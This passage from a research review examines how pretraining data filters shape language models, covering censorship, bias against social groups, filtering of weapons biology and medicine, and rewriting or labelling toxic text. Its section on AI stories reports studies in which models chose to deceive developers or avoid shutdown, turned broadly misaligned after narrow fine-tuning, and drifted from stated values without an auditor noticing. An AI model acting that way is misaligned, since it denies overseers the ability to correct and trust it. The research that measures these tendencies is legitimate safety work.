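Political censorship provides a natural experiment in filtering, because developers have trained models on the text that censors left. The Chinese government has blocked Chinese Wikipedia since 2015. Readers in mainland China use Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that in 2019 was 16 times as large as Chinese Wikipedia. Its staff review every edit before publication, its editors must register their real names, and on sensitive subjects it accepts only government media as sources. It has no page about the killings around Tiananmen Square on June 4, 1989.

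*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared two sets of word embeddings that other researchers had trained with the same method, one on each encyclopedia. It measured whether words for a political idea lay closer to positive or negative words. One list of these positive and negative words reflected Chinese propaganda, with stability and prosperity as positive and chaos and decline as negative. The other contained general words of praise and criticism. A negative number in the table means that the Baidu Baike embeddings had the less favourable associations. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

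| Subject | Stability against chaos | General praise against criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Protests and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

The differences are large and consistent for the Party and the people it praises. For freedom and protest, the difference appears only with the propaganda words, so these ideas seem to be linked in Baidu Baike with disorder rather than with bad things in general.

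Dissidents are the odd case, because the two lists give opposite results. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike contains too little about them for clear associations to form. Two thirds of the 18 people in this category had more links on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. If a censor deletes nearly everything about someone, a model may form no clear associations with that person rather than negative ones. The small-sample problem with rare entities would have the same effect.

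The researchers also tested whether these associations affect a practical task. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative headlines, using the same labelled headlines and changing only the embeddings. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, the classifiers rated headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and protest more negatively, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. One of them marked "Tsai Ing-wen: Hope Hong Kong Can Enjoy Democracy as Taiwan Does" as negative, although human readers considered it positive.

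Overall accuracy was almost the same with either encyclopedia, at 82.8% and 81.6% for the best classifier, so a developer who checked only the average would have seen no problem. That classifier also had smaller political gaps than the simplest one. For headlines about freedom, its gap was 0.04, compared with 0.13 for the simplest classifier.

Yang and Roberts say they can't separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the two encyclopedias, partly because censorship also affects who becomes an editor and what editors know and are willing to write. Both have since worked on a more controlled test, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on additional Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 government-scripted news articles, the model gave answers in Chinese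 that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web pages.

This experiment added text instead of removing it, but either can change the mix of text a model learns from. Text on the open web is already skewed. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus made largely from Common Crawl, Waight and colleagues matched 1.6% of all documents to state-coordinated news. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that banned those sites would miss most of them.

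Small languages may be more exposed to skew from filtering. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of Uyghur web data. A quality classifier that scores polished news articles highly could raise that share.

Developers can also use filters to counter this kind of skew. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian web pages by topic because Russian law suppresses views on LGBT rights that differ from the state's. They feared that the model would otherwise learn hostility towards LGBT people from the one-sided text that remains online. The filter reduces that hostility, but it can't restore what Russians would have written without the law, and it may leave the model with very little Russian text on the subject.

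### Does post-training correct the difference?

Filtering's effects may matter less in practice because people use models only after post-training, which teaches them to be polite and even-handed. Two experiments offer some support. Li, Chen and colleagues measured general toxicity and found that, after post-training, a model trained on 4chan data was no more toxic than one trained without it. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that a gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training, but that test concerned training text about AI, and both models had also been trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. Neither experiment tested whether post-training removes a difference in how a model treats social groups.

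The experiment on Chinese news is evidence against relying on post-training. Waight and colleagues gave each Llama model standard post-training after training it on the additional articles, and the political slant remained. That post-training was in English, while the effect was strongest in Chinese, so post-training in Chinese might have done more. Finished commercial models show a similar pattern. When the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in both languages, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions about other subjects. The researchers found the same pattern in the newest models at the time of publication, though they can't prove that state media in the training data is the cause.

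Post-training is probably better at correcting a model's manner than at filling gaps in its knowledge. A few thousand examples may be enough to teach a model not to insult Muslims, but they can't contain everything that a filter deleted from memoirs, local news and health guides, and models seem to need many documents to learn facts about rare entities. Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest that what a model learns first may be hard to change later. Training GPT-2 from scratch on text edited to contain no mention of women moved its score for them by 6.6 points, while further training an already trained GPT-2 on the same text moved it by only 0.5.

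Later stages can also repeat a filter's mistakes. The reward models behind post-training often prefer mainstream white English, as Mire and colleagues found, and guardrails may add to the problem. Stranisci and colleagues ran three of them on the sentences that pretraining filters had flagged:

| Guardrail | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
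| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed moderately well with C4's blocklist, scoring about 0.5 after correction for chance, and Llama Guard scored half that. The two student annotators reviewed a sample that deliberately included many disputed sentences, and they would have kept 91.3% of the text in it that a guardrail flagged.

If these rates carry over to conversations, a chatbot could learn from less text about transgender people and then have some of its answers about them blocked. However, the guardrails were tested on sentences from the web, and a chatbot's answers are usually milder.

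## What happens when a hazardous subject, or AI itself, is filtered out?

Toxicity and quality filters remove knowledge as a side effect. Developers also remove some subjects on purpose, because a model that never learned something dangerous is harder to misuse. Researchers have trained models with and without these subject filters and measured what each model knew about the filtered subject and closely related ones, an experiment that has rarely been run for social groups.

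### Biological weapons

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. Its developer can train it to refuse dangerous questions, but a user can usually undo that with a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of such a model from the start.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each training document for key terms, which a language model listed from 24,453 documents on the relevant biology. Any document that contains at least two of those terms goes to the second stage, a small classifier that determines whether to delete it. More than 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so the whole filter uses less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

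The strictest version skips the classifier and deletes every document the word list catches, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more specialised text. A weaker version uses the classifier in the final stage and deletes only 4.96% there. The classifier therefore classified as harmless almost half of the documents that the word list caught in that stage.

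The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on harmless facts related to biological weapons. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that doesn't show the model the options together. On that version, the models trained on filtered data scored about the same as random guessing.

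Scores for common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology hardly changed. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards could.

A word list like this one is more likely to remove harmless biology text than general-knowledge text. O'Brien and colleagues warn that deleting so much text may affect models in ways that standard tests miss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering one domain can have large unintended effects on another.

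The filtered models lacked facts about weapons biology, but they could still answer questions about it when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false documents on the missing subject, hoping to make the models even more ignorant of it. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' test scores. They suspect the models learned no coherent false beliefs because the team had produced the documents one by one, without an overall structure. Text left after filtering might have more effect if it consistently leans the same way, as a long run of crime reports about one group would.

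### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford compared document and token filters on medicine, a safer subject for measuring the damage filtering does to neighbouring fields. To filter tokens, they first had to decide which words in a sentence count as medical. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable subject. Another language model picked out 600 features with medical descriptions.

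They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Finally, they trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels, which needed little enough compute to run on the full corpus.

Filtering became more effective as models grew. With token filtering, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Both kinds of filter brought scores on two medical exams down to around chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

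Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also compared the two kinds of filter, at four model sizes. The table shows how much each filter raised a model's loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Parameters | Document filter: medicine | Document filter: biology | Token filter: medicine | Token filter: biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +2.39 | +0.80 |
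| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | +2.47 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +2.61 | +0.72 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +3.04 | +1.01 |

With either filter, the loss on biology rose about a quarter to a third as much as the loss on medicine. The loss on other subjects changed far less. The effect on biology shows no clear trend with size. The jump for token filtering in the last row coincides with a stricter setting that removed 20% of tokens instead of 15%.

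On these figures, token filtering removes more medical knowledge than document filtering but isn't more selective. Rathi and Radford made a fairer comparison, between filters with the same effect on medical knowledge, and found token filtering more selective. A document filter strict enough to double its effect on medical knowledge might more than double the loss of biology knowledge. They also found that a stricter threshold and a larger model can make up for a poor classifier, but stricter thresholds also worsened predictions of non-medical text.

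When Rathi and Radford asked the filtered models about health, some answers were nonsense, such as the description of bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Others were fluent but false, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer.

The researchers then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

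The filtered models recognised medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered one, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. They seem to have learned mainly that medicine is unfamiliar. A model trained on very little text about several small groups might similarly confuse those groups with one another, although this experiment doesn't test that.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering seems to work better on weapons biology than on toxicity. In the experiments with 4chan text, some exposure to abuse made a model easier to steer away from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove harmful content. These models didn't consistently resist further harmful training better than unfiltered ones.

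They suggest that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to remove. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can delete nearly all of its sources. A tendency, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so deleting the worst documents may not prevent it.

Rathi and Radford also point out that filtering out medical text removes nearly all medical terms from the training data, but filtering out abusive text leaves most of the words that abusers use, because those words also appear in other contexts.

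The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which filtering appears to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Image generators also fit this pattern. *No Safe Dose* (2026) tested a generator trained without any images that a safety filter considered unsafe, and 16.6% of its output was still unsafe. Further training on only safe images raised that to 25.3%, a bigger increase than in generators originally trained on some unsafe images. By contrast, in *Deep Ignorance*, further training on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge of weapons biology.

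The comparison isn't perfect, because filtering the images didn't remove unsafe concepts from the whole system. With a safer version of CLIP interpreting the prompts, the unsafe share before further training fell to 9.6%. Some of the unsafe output therefore seems to depend on what CLIP had learned elsewhere.

Filters do affect a model's tendencies, at least at first. The strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tested halved toxic output. The hypothesis is more convincing as a claim about how long such changes last.

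If it is right, a toxicity filter that deletes health guides and memoirs along with abuse could remove facts about a social group in a way that is quite hard to reverse, while the intended reduction in hostility would be easier to undo. None of these experiments involved a social group, so this is an inference.

### Stories about AI

Many books and web pages describe AI systems that deceive or attack people. A model trained on such text might behave the same way when a prompt identifies it as an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this by varying the text about AI in models' training data.

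The researchers compared models with 6.9 billion parameters and started their baseline from the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered most discussion of AI out of one model's training data. For other models, they added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, equal to about 1% of the training text. The AI behaves badly in one set of these documents and well in the other.

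They then gave the models 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer two actions. One action is misaligned, meaning for example that the AI deceives its developers or avoids being shut down. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when the prompt said it was an AI:

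| Training text | Covered, before post-training | Not covered, before | Covered, after post-training | Not covered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Unfiltered, bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Unfiltered, good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Filtered, good behaviour added | 4% | 4% | 11% | 9% |

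Filtering alone lowered the misalignment rate by 14 percentage points in the covered situations. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because the unfiltered model was the most inclined to choose an option for its position in the list. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that chose purely by position would score 50%, and a weaker preference for position also pulls the score towards 50%. They trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary between training runs.

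Adding documents that show an AI behaving well had a much larger effect than filtering. The researchers think this is because the filtered model was trained on almost no text about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. The added documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it.

The added documents probably also helped because they resembled the test. Each covered question had about 2,800 matching documents about good behaviour. The other questions had none, but the same language model wrote both sets of questions from texts on AI safety. Adding fiction instead, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a loyal AI companion, helped far less. Likewise, a developer who wants to improve how a model treats a group may gain little from friendly text that doesn't show the relevant situations.

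Post-training reduced the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one from 14 points to 10. Without the sentence identifying the model as an AI, the advantage was only 4 points.

The model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also did better after post-training than the unfiltered model. This resembles the 4chan result, but it depended on timing. When the researchers added the examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate after post-training was about 47%, worse than the unfiltered model's 41%.

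### How easily later training changes the result

The researchers next gave the four main models further training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixes gave consistent protection. In one published example, the model pretrained without AI text answered a question about gender, after training on bad medical advice, by arguing that men should hold most of the power to make decisions. One selected answer doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a model can produce text hostile to a group after training on an unrelated subject.

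Harmless further training, on computer code and multiple-choice questions, had no such effect. The models' misalignment rates stayed roughly the same as after post-training.

Larger models can be just as easy to redirect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 110 billion parameters using an invented world of trading ships. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules even when doing so costs money. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the ship favored by the charter was also the most profitable.

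In later tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced just 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13%. The model could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so an auditor who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. Training the largest model on text about the charter before fine-tuning raised its adherence to those two rules from 19% to 53%. The improvement was smaller when that text only described the rules and didn't show anyone applying them.

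These results mostly support the hypothesis in *Deep Ignorance*. Changing the pretraining text changed a model's tendencies, sometimes by a lot, but a small amount of contrary training could reverse the change. Restoring knowledge of weapons biology after filtering was much harder.

### The picture of AI that remains

The blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* deletes any document that contains a term such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "transformer". It also deletes documents that combine a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a word from several other lists, which include "dangerous" and "kills" but also "goals" and "consciousness".

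The researchers designed the blocklist to catch all 230 sample documents about harmful AI or similar beings while deleting less than a tenth of the corpus, so it also catches much ordinary writing about science, software, ecology and government. One deleted document is a report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. Another is a podcast transcript that includes an advertisement for a networking course and a remark about humans fighting a rival intelligent species.

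A filter like this probably keeps a much larger share of product pages than of criticism. It could keep an advertisement for a robot vacuum cleaner but would remove a newspaper report that the same machine is dangerous. The remaining text may describe AI as harmless gadgets, or it may contain too little about AI to give a clear picture. The filtered corpus is public, so anyone could check by sorting its remaining mentions of machines by context.

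Personality tests suggest that the filtered model had too little relevant training data. Each question offered four answers, two of which expressed a trait more strongly than the others. The filtered model's scores were generally closer to random guessing than those of the other models, which the researchers attribute to a poor understanding of how an AI should behave. This made it look worse than the unfiltered model on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, because random answers on those traits are worse than informed ones. The word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike seem to have had too little data about Chinese dissidents as well.

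Post-training removed most of the differences in personality scores. It gave the models many examples of how an assistant talks, which may be enough to fill this gap. Few groups of people are likely to get as much attention in post-training.

### A tool for censors

A filter that can remove text about weapons biology can also remove text about a massacre or a banned political party. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make filters and other safety methods more effective are also improving the tools of censorship. Censors could use a word list to remove mentions of particular events, or a good classifier to remove whole viewpoints.

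Pretraining filters are the hardest of these tools to misuse, because a censor needs control over the entire training process and a lot of computing power. They also have the deepest effect, since a model can't repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies it later. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 newspaper report that Chinese developers filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of sensitive keywords.

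If a filter can withstand 300 million tokens of further training on weapons biology, as *Deep Ignorance* reports, people who download a censored model might also find it hard to restore the missing history. They could put the history in a prompt, and the model could probably use it, but they would first have to know what was missing and where to find it.

Ball and Hackemann accept that alignment research prevents serious harm, and they don't want it to stop. They consider it clear misuse to apply these methods in ways that violate internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or that serve a few powerful actors at everyone else's expense. Keeping weapons biology out of an open-weight model doesn't plausibly meet either condition. The case for removing it is especially strong for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall downloaded copies or monitor how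 people use them.

The case for filtering is weaker for a model that stays on a company's own servers. Rathi and Radford suggest that the company could offer the public a filtered version and give trusted users a fuller one. To avoid training two models from scratch, it could train the missing subject back into the filtered one. A biologist would then lose less to the filter, if the company counted them as a trusted user.

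Social groups are a harder case for this definition of misuse. A government could classify memoirs by gay writers as harmful to children and describe their removal as a safety measure. The filtering technique would be the same as for weapons, so the dispute would be about whether the memoirs are dangerous and who decides. The evidence of danger is far stronger for weapons biology than for a memoir.

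Outsiders can't judge the effects of filtering without knowing what a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none gives precise details of what they removed or how much. O'Brien's team published its own code and models but withheld its dataset of filtered text as a precaution. Withholding such text is much easier to defend when it is about weapons biology than when it is about a minority.

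## How can developers reduce harmful text without distorting the rest?

Outsiders rarely see what a filter removed, but its developer can compare the text before and after filtering and measure any skew before training a model. If the filter distorts the text about a group, the developer can make the filter more precise or find an alternative to deleting the harmful pages.

### An audit before training

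The audit starts with a list of entities, common and rare, and the names people use for them. The developer searches the unfiltered text for documents that mention each entity, then runs the whole pipeline on those documents, because small gaps at each step compound.

The share of an entity's documents that a filter keeps limits how much it can skew the contexts in which the entity appears. If the pipeline deletes 5% of the documents about an entity, each context's share can change by at most five percentage points, although a context that made up 3% could disappear. An average sample in Stranisci and Hardmeier's audit contained 5,292 mentions of post-colonial women, and Perspective removed 0.11% of them, or about six. Six mentions are too few to sort by context, but losing them can't have changed the mix much.

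For entities that lose more, the developer sorts the documents by context. *Organize the Web* (2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that labels web pages by topic and format and can show how a quality filter changes the make-up of a corpus. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) lists the tool's 24 topics, which include health, religion, and crime and law, and its 24 formats, which include news articles, personal blogs and spam. None of these labels identifies politely worded hostility, so the developer would have to add one, and someone should check a few hundred of the labels by hand.

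The developer can now calculate a keep rate for each entity in each context. To estimate a keep rate r to within a margin m, 95% of the time, the number of documents needed is about

n = 3.84 × r × (1 − r) / m²

Estimating a keep rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes a sample of 96 documents. If personal blogs make up a tenth of the documents about an entity, the developer needs nearly 1,000 documents about it to get 96 from blogs. If one document in 100,000 mentions the entity, finding them means searching almost 100 million documents, which is still a small part of a modern web corpus.

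Developers need larger samples to measure the skew from a strict filter, because the skew depends on the ratio between keep rates, which is hard to estimate when few documents pass. Suppose a filter keeps about 9% of both blogs and crime reports. In a sample of 100 of each, only about nine of each would pass, and the estimated ratio could be wrong by a factor of 2.4 in either direction. Developers would need about 470 of each to reduce that error to a factor of 1.5.

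For a very rare entity, the developer can use every document and compare the filter with random deletion. The invented group has 150 documents, 60 of them first-person, and filter A keeps 50 documents, six of them first-person. If the developer repeatedly deletes 100 of the 150 documents at random, about 20 first-person documents will remain on average, and nearly always between 14 and 26. Six is far outside that range, so even 150 documents are enough to detect a skew this large. If many of the pages share a website, the random deletions should remove whole sites, or the range will be too narrow.

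With only a dozen documents, almost any result could be due to chance. The developer could pool similar entities, such as several hundred villages, to learn how the filter treats villages in general.

Finally, someone has to read a sample of the text that remains after filtering. Labels and counts can look fine even when the text is junk. For example, native speakers found lists of search terms in the C4 text labeled as African American Language. Counting mentions also doesn't show who wrote a page. The "about" pages that Lucy and colleagues used are a better guide to that.

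### Separating discussion from abuse

If the audit finds that a filter deletes health guides and news along with abuse, the obvious remedy is a better classifier. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) divides pages into three classes. A "toxic" page promotes something harmful, a "topical" page discusses it without promoting it, and a "safe" page does neither. For example, a history of riots and a guide to recovering from an eating disorder are both topical.

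They wrote a prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to apply these definitions, and tested it on 491 web pages labelled by two experts. The prompt caught 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. Perspective caught 51%, and 80% of its flags were correct. The prompt worked much worse with other models, catching only 23% of the toxic pages with Gemma 2.

Mendu and colleagues also used the prompt to label three million pages:

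| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, any kind | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Discussing hate or violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Discussing misinformation or bias | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Discussing sex | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Discussing illegal activity | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Discussing self-harm | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

They conclude that keyword filters often remove valuable discussion, but most of these figures are evidence against that. Discussion makes up a larger share of both filtered corpora than of Common Crawl, largely because quality filters remove so many shopping pages. The exception is discussion of sex in C4. Its share didn't rise, probably because of C4's blocklist, while the share of every other kind of discussion roughly doubled.

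A large model is too expensive to run on trillions of tokens, so the team trained HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters, to reproduce the labels a large model gives when using the prompt. It does this well for sexual content. For hate and violence, it found only 44% of the pages that the large model had labelled toxic, and 41% of the pages it flagged did not have that label. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms, across all kinds of harm, were pages that report a hateful statement or an attack without endorsing it. A filter built on it could therefore delete news about attacks on a minority while missing much of the hateful text about that minority.

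HarmFormer may also flag harmless text more often than Perspective, the tool it would replace. On 1,680 short texts from an OpenAI test set, HarmFormer caught 84% of the harmful ones and Perspective caught 55%, but 36% of HarmFormer's flags were wrong, compared with 18% of Perspective's. Mendu and colleagues tested only English text, didn't compare error rates between social groups, and left training a model on the filtered text to future work.

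*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that classifiers confuse using hateful words with mentioning them, and that teaching them the difference helps. But a classifier that keeps text quoting abuse may also keep harassment disguised as an objection to hate.

### Rewriting and adding context

Even a perfect classifier would not solve the problem of pages that are both abusive and informative. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, faced this problem with Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. Such text is scarce, and much of it is offensive by today's standards. An existing toxicity classifier helped little because it tended to give high scores to text that had many capital letters or contained words such as "army".

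The team trained a classifier, Celadon, to score each text from 0 to 3 for five kinds of harm. If the scores total 7 or more, Llama 3.1 rewrites the text. If they total 4 to 6, or the text has a single score of 3, Llama adds a warning that explains what is wrong with it. All other texts stay unchanged. Celadon took 5 minutes to score 100,000 texts on one processor, and Llama took 205, so using Llama only where it is needed saves a lot of computing time.

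These thresholds are lenient. A text that calls for violence against an ethnic group could score 3 for race and 3 for violence. With that total of 6, it would stay in the training data in full, with a warning. The Apertus developers, by contrast, counted any total above zero as toxic.

Llama is instructed to keep the style and tone of the original, but when a text contains only a hateful belief, Llama writes an argument against that belief instead. A racist editorial from 1890 could then enter the corpus as a plea for tolerance, misrepresenting what newspapers printed at the time. Arnett and colleagues didn't train a model on the rewritten text, so the effects of doing so are unknown.

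Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did train models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had Llama rewrite those that scored 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts and other explanatory text. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and turned those conversations into moral lessons. After pretraining, every model went through safety training and then further training on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests then succeeded:

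| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals also added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons also added | 20.0% |

Deleting everything mildly harmful made the model slightly less safe, and rewriting made it safer. But rewritten pages can lose facts. One original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, that shows the bodies of three Black victims. In the published part of the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains that lynchings were connected to racism. This part omits the place, the year and the victims' race, and adds the detail about trees.

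Rewriting also changes the context in which a group is mentioned. When an archive page becomes a conversation between a parent and child, a group that often appears on flagged pages may come to appear mostly in lessons about prejudice. Maini and colleagues tested safety, general ability and whether the models refused harmless requests, but not what the models associate with particular groups.

Newer methods try to stay closer to the original text. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) shows that a general language model can rewrite toxic text without special training for the task. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate several versions of each text and keep the one that best combines low toxicity with similar meaning. They fine-tuned GPT2-XL on hate speech rewritten this way, and the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts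 fell from 42% to 18%. The Detoxify classifier both picked the rewritten versions and scored the model's output, so the improvement may partly reflect adaptation to that classifier. If Detoxify overrates the toxicity of harmless sentences containing "gay", for instance, the method may favour versions that leave the word out. The tests covered toxicity and general knowledge, and the models had already been through ordinary pretraining.

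The rewriting model also adds its own biases. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that when a language model rewrites text, the core meaning stays the same, but classifiers then tend to classify the writer as older, male and politically liberal. If that holds for pretraining data, rewriting a young woman's memoir could remove her style of writing while keeping the events.

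Repeatedly training models on synthetic text may be riskier. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) did this with a dataset of biographies and found that bias can grow before overall quality shows strong signs of decline. A single round of rewriting is much milder, so their result is a reason to check rewritten text rather than evidence against using it. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which describes synthetic training data for Indian languages, includes such a check, comparing word associations for religion, caste and race in the source text with those in the text generated from it.

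### Labelling harmful text and keeping it

Developers can label training text for toxicity instead of deleting or rewriting it. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). MEDA puts a toxicity score in front of some of the training samples, while INST uses a sentence, such as a statement that the post is non-toxic. Once the model is in use, the developer puts the non-toxic label in front of every prompt.

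They used Perspective to score the text for toxicity, labelled most samples that scored at least 0.5 as toxic and most that scored below 0.1 as non-toxic, and left the rest unlabelled. For comparison, they trained models on text in which harmless samples replaced the 4.1% that scored 0.5 or more. This filter reduced the probability of a toxic continuation by 17%, and INST reduced it by 61%. Almost all of INST's reduction depended on including the label in the prompt, which made a difference of 54 percentage points.

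General ability hardly changed with any of these methods. The models also got slightly better at recognising offensive text, by 1.3% with INST and 2.5% with the filter. A second filter, which deleted whole documents without replacing them, made another model 8% worse at recognising offensive text than its unfiltered counterpart. So a filter's side effects depend partly on whether the developer replaces the deleted text.

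Because labelling deletes nothing, every context keeps its original share of the text. The abusive text also stays, and anyone who can write the prompt can ask for more of it by using the toxic label. Labelling doesn't correct a biased classifier's mistakes either. If Perspective scores harmless African American English as toxic, the model learns to associate the dialect with the toxic label, and a prompt for non-toxic text may steer it away from the dialect. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's biases could affect their method, but they didn't test for this.

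### Adding text from the affected community

None of these methods creates text that was missing to begin with. In the invented example, filter A leaves 3,320 documents about a group, of which 400, or 12%, are first-person. To restore the original share of 40%, the developer would have to add about 1,550 first-person documents, perhaps from the 3,600 the filter deleted. Giving the remaining 400 more weight, as OpenAI did with images for DALL·E 2, would also restore the share, but the model would train repeatedly on the same few people's accounts.

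In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) directly tested how added training text changes a model's associations with a group. They asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair applies the stereotype to a queer person and the other applies it to a straight or cisgender person. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about the queer person, so 50 is neutral.

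They fine-tuned 16 models on about four million sentences of news about LGBTQ+ issues and, separately, on a similar amount of text from tweets:

| | Original models | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 66.5 | 57.2 | 49.5 |
| Average distance from 50 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Models that scored below 50 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The mean score after training on tweets is close to the ideal of 50, but only because half of the models overshot and now apply the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people. Measured by how far each model is from 50, tweets are only a little better than news, though both are still a clear improvement. The gains were smaller for some groups, including nonbinary and asexual people, who probably appear less often in the added text.

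Felkner and colleagues collected the tweets by searching for hashtags, such as those used in campaigns against anti-transgender laws, without checking who had written them. Training on these tweets would skew a model toward political argument and away from ordinary life. The team also didn't fine-tune any models on unrelated tweets, so some of the change may come from the extra training or the style of the text. The experiment used already pretrained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much text a developer would have to add during pretraining.

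### Deduplication that preserves balance

Deduplication deletes a great deal of data and can change the mix of what remains, even though it isn't meant to remove harm. Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied this in *FairDeDup*, using LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. A common method, SemDeDup, groups similar images and keeps one from each set of near-duplicates, without regard to who is pictured. The FairDeDup method starts with 110 descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Within each group of similar images, it finds the description that the images kept so far match least well, then keeps the image that best matches that description from the next set of near-duplicates.

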